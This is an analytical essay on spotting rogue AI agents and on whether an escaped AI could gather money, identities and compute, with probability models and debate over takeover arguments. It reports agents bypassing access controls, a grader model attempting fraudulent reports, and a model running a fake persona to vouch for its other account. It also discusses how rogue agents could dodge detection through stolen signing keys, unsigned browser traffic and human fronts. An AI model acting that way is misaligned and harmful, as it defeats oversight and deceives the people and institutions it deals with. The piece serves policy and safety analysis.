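Only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct, although the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of agents and 99 percent of legitimate customers. If an employee needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If the company closes every flagged account without checking, it loses 10,000 customers to stop ten agents.

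The detector would have to flag only about one innocent account in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be correct. Or the company could run a second check on the flagged accounts. If that check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about ten rogue accounts and 100 innocent ones. A third such check would leave about ten rogue accounts and one innocent one. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because every detector would probably flag a customer with strange but lawful habits. The checks therefore need to use different kinds of evidence, such as payment patterns for the first and a phone call for the second.

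Employees who see 999 false alarms also learn to expect the next alarm to be false. OpenAI's report does not say that this explains the decision of 27 June, but that decision is the sort of mistake one would expect after many false alarms.

Using AI to check the alarms would cut the labour, but AI checkers can also miss problems or misbehave. Forlini describes an agent that got past access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The AI model grading its work didn't consistently flag this. On 6 October, another model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. This should reveal problems sooner, but false alarms can now occur in many more runs.

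### When most automated customers are lawful

Banks and websites have long treated automation as a warning sign. A customer who clicks too fast or is active around the clock may be a bot, and bots have mostly been used for spam or fraud. Automation is weaker evidence of abuse when lawful agents use the same services. Coinbase had counted 69,000 active agents on its x402 payment system by April 2026.

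As lawful automation grows, rogue accounts become harder to pick out by looking for automation, even if the agents running them get no better at hiding. In the example, suppose all ten rogue accounts look automated. If 1 percent of the lawful accounts are automated too, about one in 1,000 automated accounts is rogue. If lawful automation grows to 30 percent, the share falls to about one in 30,000.

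Identifiers could make agents easy to spot again. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, so that people dealing with it could look up information about the system. A simpler version, called Web Bot Auth, is already in use on the web. An agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and websites can check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Visa's protocol for shopping agents authenticates them to merchants in a similar way.

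If 98 percent of the lawful agents in the example signed their requests, only 6,000 lawful accounts would be automated and unsigned. About one in 600 unsigned automated accounts would then be rogue, a higher share than before lawful agents became common. Websites could limit what unsigned programs do without blocking most lawful agents, such as shopping assistants.

Signatures would probably help most with identification. If the agent on the Medicare portal had signed its requests, Services Australia could have seen that they came from OpenAI and called the company in June, provided somebody was looking. On the German wiki, the agents' usernames and network addresses happened to identify them.

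But a signature only shows who vouches for an agent, so it doesn't reveal the agent's intentions. An agent with a willing sponsor could sign in the sponsor's name, and one that stole a signing key could pass as the key owner's agent until the owner cancelled the key. An agent can also send unsigned requests through an ordinary browser and pretend to be a person. This is the hardest method to prevent, because websites can't require a signature from everyone without also requiring human visitors to identify themselves.

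Web Bot Auth and the payment schemes are voluntary. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This helps people recognize an AI when the developer complies, but it doesn't give the agent an identifier that a bank or website could trace.

### Reporting rules

A report from one company can help another interpret its own records. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both sent the suspicious account names to a shared body, that body might have matched them before 20 July. Reports would also help with the selection problem, since researchers could count incidents that companies now disclose only by choice.

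California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The term mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so a copied file of Australian health statistics would probably not qualify.

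The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had met it, Australia would have heard after about 60 days instead of 84. The deadline would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI learned that its model was involved.

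Australia doesn't yet have such a rule. In November 2026, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says companies will have to report breaches. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation as only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report.

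OpenAI published a voluntary framework on 16 September, along with six reports. None of them covered the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting other organizations go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Giving the owner of a flawed system time to fix it is a good reason to delay telling the public, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner.

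METR wants companies to track all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has some interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to do this work. Still, its investigators had only six days on site and relied on OpenAI to decide what to redact.

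Both the laws and METR's proposal depend on a company that runs the agent, keeps its logs and can be made to answer questions. If an agent had left its developer's servers, the first report would have to come from someone it had dealt with, like the student who warned about the malware or the maintainer who refused it.

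## How do the steps combine, and would greater intelligence remove the obstacles?

An agent that had left its developer's servers would need to complete several steps before it had people and machines working for it. Most trials have tested these steps one at a time, and nobody has measured the chance that a complete plan would succeed. The models below therefore use made-up inputs, and their percentages only illustrate how the answer depends on those assumptions.

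### Chains and alternatives

Suppose an AI has to earn money, find somewhere to keep it, hire people, order equipment and get processors to run on. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all five work is

0.8^5 ≈ 33 percent.

The plan will probably fail, even though each step will probably work on its own. A sceptic can make the old argument look even weaker by dividing the plan into more steps.

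Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his complaints is that people multiply the stages without asking what success at the early ones would reveal. An AI that has already earned a million dollars is probably a capable one, so its chances at the next step should go up. Suppose it is equally likely to be a strong AI, with a 95 percent chance at every step, or a weak one, with a 65 percent chance. The average for a single step is still 80 percent, but the chance of completing all five is

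½ × 0.95^5 + ½ × 0.65^5 ≈ 44 percent.

The AI may also have several ways to complete a step. If a marketplace closes its account, it might trade or ask for donations instead. With three independent options for each step, and a 50 percent chance for each option, the chance of completing the plan is

(1 − 0.5^3)^5 ≈ 51 percent.

With only one such option per step, it would be about 3 percent. So someone who believes the old argument doesn't have to show that any particular route is likely to work, as long as there are enough routes.

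### When one failure causes another

The 51 percent figure holds only if the options fail independently, which they seldom would. Suppose an AI used one company name for its bank account, marketplace profile and cloud contract. If the bank closed the account over a suspicious payment, the AI could no longer collect its fees or pay for its servers.

Suppose that at each step there is a 30 percent chance of an event that closes all three options, such as the exposure of an identity they share. Otherwise, each option works about 71 percent of the time, so its overall chance is still 50 percent. The chance of completing one step is then

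0.7 × (1 − 0.29^3) ≈ 68 percent,

and the chance of completing all five falls from 51 to 15 percent.

Separate identities would help if the AI could get them and keep them apart, but it would then have to give up some of their uses, such as having one vouch for another. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 had "Lena Brandt" vouch for its other account, anyone who saw through one had a reason to doubt both.

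Copies of the same model aren't independent either, because they tend to fail at the same things. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, runs each agent several times on the same tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of these results in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of the sets of runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore treats an AI's runs on the same task as correlated. These are mostly software tasks, so the figures may not carry over to selling or hiring, but they suggest that a thousand copies give an AI far fewer than a thousand separate chances.

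### Trying again

An AI that fails at a step can often repeat it. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that someone catches the AI during that attempt and ends the plan. Otherwise, the AI tries again. If P is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then

P = s + (1 − s − d)P, so P = s ÷ (s + d).

If s is 5 percent and d is 2 percent, the AI eventually succeeds 71 percent of the time, even though each attempt is very likely to fail. If d is 20 percent instead, it succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The gap is much larger over five such steps in a row. The AI completes all five about 19 percent of the time in the first case, but only about 1 time in 3,000 in the second.

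The result depends only on the ratio of s to d, so making detection ten times more likely protects people as much as making the AI ten times less likely to succeed. A published success rate of 5 percent could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how many of the failed attempts are detected.

Retries also take time. At d = 2 percent, the AI makes an average of 14 attempts before it succeeds or gets caught. If each attempt takes three days, as the Bottleneck trial did, one step takes six weeks on average.

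The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance, whereas METR's results suggest that an agent that has failed once will probably fail again. Suppose half of the obstacles are beyond the AI, and it has a 10 percent chance per attempt at the others. Its average for a first attempt is still 5 percent. With d = 2 percent, though, its chance of eventual success is

½ × 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 42 percent,

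not 71 percent. An AI that could recognize a hopeless obstacle and switch to another route would recover some of the difference.

### Long projects

A single long job is also a chain, because an agent can go wrong at any point in it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model of this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. METR summarizes an agent by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent's horizon is one hour, Ord's model gives it a

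0.5^5 ≈ 3 percent

chance at a five-hour task.

Ord withdrew the model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail per minute as a task continues. In Hamilton's version, the chance of success at a task of length t is

0.5^((t ÷ h)^k),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and k describes how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 gives Ord's old model. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents, which raises the chance at the five-hour task to 16 percent. For humans, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same one-hour horizon would succeed 28 percent of the time.

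Zhao argues that METR's data can't show that an AI agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. Tasks that take humans equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. An agent's successes on long tasks come disproportionately from the easy ones, so its failure rate can seem to fall even if it stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs can help distinguish these possibilities, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a falling failure rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

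The dispute matters most for plans with many steps, since each step has to be very reliable. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the longest task an agent can do with 99 percent reliability differ by a factor of 20. He calls these estimates "deeply uncertain". A months-long project to gather money and hardware is much further outside the data than they are.

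### What better thinking would change

The obstacles in the old argument differ in how much a cleverer AI would gain on them:

| Obstacle | How better thinking could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the work | Fewer rejected jobs and repeated attempts | Faults that appear only in use |
| Poor sales judgement | Better products, sent to likelier buyers | Strangers' limited time and trust |
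| Weak planning | No wasted days, and deliveries that arrive when workers do | Other people's delays |
| Identity checks | Finding a lenient supplier or a human sponsor | The AI's lack of a legal identity |
| Settlement and delivery times | Fewer orders, or several at once | The schedules of banks and couriers |
| Market size | More strategies in more markets | The limit on what each strategy can hold |
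| Experiments | Fewer and better-chosen ones | The time each one takes |
| Rivals | Staying ahead of them | Rivals also improve |

Recent experience supports the first few rows of the table, since newer models have done better on the Remote Labor Index and in Anthropic's office shop, although they also had better tools. Mythos 5's GitHub accounts show that skill can defeat a light identity check, but greater intelligence alone can't get an AI a passport. Without its own identity documents, an AI could still persuade someone to open a bank account for it. The table therefore doesn't show which obstacles are permanent, because an AI might avoid an obstacle that it can't remove.

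One difficult step can limit the whole plan if the AI can't find a way around it. Raising the chance of success at each of the five steps from 80 to 95 percent would raise the overall chance from 33 to 77 percent. But if one step stayed at 20 percent, the plan would succeed at most 20 percent of the time, even if the AI were perfect at the other four.

### How much faster could it go?

Speed has a similar limit. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that faster processing helps only with the part of a job that it speeds up. If a share w of the time goes on something else, such as waiting for a delivery, and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

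1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)

times faster. This is known as Amdahl's law. If 30 percent of the time is outside waiting, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person finishes 2.7 times sooner. An AI that thinks a million times as fast finishes only 3.3 times sooner.

In a hypothetical 100-day project to build a machine, a human engineer spends 70 days on design and paperwork and 30 days waiting for three rounds of parts, each of which takes ten days to arrive. An AI a million times faster would do the 70 days of work in six seconds but still wait 30 days for the parts.

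A believer in superintelligence would object to Amdahl's law's assumption that the amount of waiting stays the same. A better engineer might get the design right the first time and wait only ten days, which would make the project ten times faster. Or the AI could order three versions at once and throw two away, if it had the money. Yudkowsky's imagined mind would have more than 8,000 years of thinking time while it waited 72 hours for its DNA. It could plan a response to every result it could imagine, but it couldn't know which result it would get.

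Waiting also gives other people more time to notice the project. If the chance of discovery were 1 percent each day, the project would have a 90 percent chance of staying secret for ten days, a 74 percent chance for 30 days, and a 37 percent chance for 100 days.

### Rivals with the same abilities

Some steps depend on how good an AI is, and others on how much better it is than its competitors. To build a working website for a client, an agent only has to be good enough to build it. But when several agents compete to buy the same underpriced share, exploit the same flawed smart contract or attract the same reader's attention, an agent gains no advantage from an improvement they all share.

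A simple model of a contest gives an AI of ability a, facing a rival of ability b, a chance of winning equal to

a ÷ (a + b).

If an AI and its rival both become twice as able, their chances of winning stay the same. An AI ten times as able as its only rival would win 91 percent of the time. Against ten such rivals, it would win only half the time, because their combined ability would equal its own.

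GPT-5's search for smart contracts that had not yet been robbed made a simulated profit of $218, which a single competitor could have wiped out. If an equally good agent had searched the same contracts, each could have expected to win half of the money and, after paying the full cost of its own search, to lose about $1,600. Defenders such as banks and cloud providers are also competitors, because they can use better AI to keep intruders out.

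In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls this objection the "balance of power" and accepts it as a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new technology. But he thinks it fails if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because then only the total strength of the AIs compared with the humans matters. A bank's AI, for example, might cooperate with the rogue AI by letting it in.

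That reply depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board during the Hugging Face incident, so agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it. But they came from one company and were working on the same test, which made cooperation easy. Nobody has shown that AIs from competing companies would side with each other against the people who run them. If they didn't, an AI's rivals would limit its profits in almost every market it entered.

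### The case for intelligence as a master resource

People who accept the old argument think intelligence can be turned into every other resource. The simplest objection is that the most intelligent people don't run the world. Most professors are not rich, and presidents are seldom the cleverest people in their countries. The writer Dwarkesh Patel raises this objection in an essay on conflating intelligence with power.

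*ai is not normal technology* (2026) answers that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and that powerful people get as much of it as they can by hiring physicists. A person also needs courage and goals, but a computer doesn't need courage, people will give it goals, and it can hire both humans and other AIs. The physicist example partly supports Patel, however, because the old argument requires intelligence to lead to power, and the physicists generally didn't end up in charge.

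An AI's ability to copy itself is a better answer to these obstacles. A brilliant person can do only one person's work and has to persuade others to help, which takes money or status. An AI with enough processors could fill a whole company with copies of itself that don't need to be recruited or paid. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs.

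But the people on that planet would have their own computers and power stations, which nobody on Earth could switch off, whereas the AIs would start on ours. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent property and servers for them, so that an AI "headquarters" would officially belong to a person and the authorities would have trouble recognizing it. That is plausible, since the police can't inspect every rented building, but it requires allies who stay loyal for a long time, and no experiment has tested whether they would.

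#### Satoshi Nakamoto

At least one person has built a fortune without revealing a face or a legal name. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in October 2008 and started the network the following January. Satoshi worked with volunteers through emails and forum posts until about 2011, and has never been conclusively identified. Researchers estimate that Satoshi obtained around 1.1 million bitcoins. At $100,000 each, a price bitcoin first reached in December 2024, they would be worth $110 billion.

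Satoshi is a much better precedent for an AI than a crime boss in prison is. Satoshi's work was writing software and text, the volunteers cooperated without knowing who they were dealing with, and the money could be held and sent without a bank. Satoshi also avoided rivals by inventing something that had no established competitors.

Satoshi's coins were worth almost nothing when Satoshi obtained them, and they became a fortune because millions of other people bought bitcoin over the next decade. Satoshi has apparently spent hardly any of them. A large sale would alarm people who watch those addresses and probably push the price down, and converting the money into dollars could reveal Satoshi's identity. So the case shows that someone can accumulate a fortune anonymously, but not that they can use it to buy a data centre.

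Satoshi is also famous because Bitcoin succeeded. People have since launched thousands of other cryptocurrencies, most of them now worthless, so attempts to invent a new kind of money rarely succeed. Whoever Satoshi was presumably already had a home, a computer and money for electricity.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against treating intelligence as a master resource. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes an AI's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its environment). They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, sees the dispute as mainly about whether more capability automatically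 brings more power.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. An AI might become a better doctor in an afternoon, but a hospital would still have to decide to use it. According to a Carnegie Endowment podcast summary, Kapoor thinks that even capable systems gain real power only through human and institutional choices.

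This fits much of what happened in the trials. The agent at Andon Market had a shop because a company signed the lease, and the agents that broke into outside systems were on machines their developer supplied. In these cases, people chose to give the agents most of their power. A believer can reply that people keep making that choice. In Karnofsky's main scenario, humans give AIs more hardware, money and responsibility because it is profitable, so an AI may not have to take much by force.

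The comparison with hospitals is weaker for an AI acting on its own. Hospitals are slow to adopt new tools because of training, liability and regulation, but an AI that steals from a smart contract doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. It needs only a few people or companies, out of millions, to do business with it. The outside limits on such an AI are identity checks, frozen accounts and vigilant staff. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits on AI's power are and should be external, which makes these checks a policy choice. If companies relaxed them to accommodate shopping agents, the limits would weaken even if no AI became more intelligent.

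#### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would ever meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, a skill relevant to making money. They also doubted it would do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think forecasting is close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because nobody can predict some of the future from the available data.

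*ai is not normal technology* calls both predictions baseless and says that events are already disproving them. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters. On the institute's trend line, models catch up with the best forecasters by mid-2027. In Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, the AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

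These results weaken the predictions but don't yet refute them. Matching the best individual forecasters falls short of clearly beating a trained team that also uses software. Hackenburg's participants changed their opinions or gave away part of a £1 bonus, which few people would call seriously acting against their own interests.

The same essay makes a better objection, that people can mistake a limit of human ability for a limit set by nature. It says human methods of predicting protein structure stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and forecasters have no such data for many questions about next year.

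Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability isn't fixed by biology either, since people become more capable when they get better tools, including AI. Their critic points to chess, where teams of a human and a computer used to beat computers playing alone, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. The example is a good reply on whether people will stay useful, but a weaker one on whether an AI could get money, because a bank's fraud-detection AI would be just as much of an obstacle if its human colleagues contributed nothing.

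### Could anyone control the whole internet?

Sceptics have also compared a superintelligent AI with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which has thousands of skilled staff, years of collected data and a store of secret software flaws. They ask why an AI should be able to take over nearly every computer within moments if the NSA couldn't do so when ordered to.

Criminals with limited resources have hijacked millions of computers. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a popular program that defenders have not fixed. Finding it may be slow, but the attacker can do that in advance, and the attack itself may then spread in minutes. An AI that could search software faster than any human team would presumably find more of these flaws than criminals do.

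The sceptics can answer that the internet consists of many different targets. A flaw in a desktop program doesn't necessarily get an attacker past the router in front of the computer, because the router runs different software. The easiest machines to hijack are the ones that criminals have already found. An AI doing all this searching would need a lot of computing power from the start, and have to use it without its owner noticing.

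Neither side's argument settles much about the more modest version of the old claim, because an AI doesn't need to control the whole internet to pay for a few processors and a courier. The comparison with the NSA is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI controls everything moments after it gets a connection, but a weak one to scenarios in which it gains a foothold over several months. But in the slower scenarios, the AI faces delays, rivals and a repeated risk of discovery that the fast ones leave out.

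### If AI improves itself

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and his colleagues predict that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop. They expect the resulting models to make every calculation about what AI can't do "moot".

A loop like this would change several of the models, because it would raise the AI's chance of success at most steps and might put the first AI to go through it far ahead of its rivals. It wouldn't directly make deliveries faster or give the AI a passport, so Alexander's conclusion also requires that a sufficiently capable AI could get around such obstacles. That seems likely for some of them. An AI that could reliably persuade one person in a thousand to let it use their identity would have little trouble with identity checks.

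Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems would remain. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.
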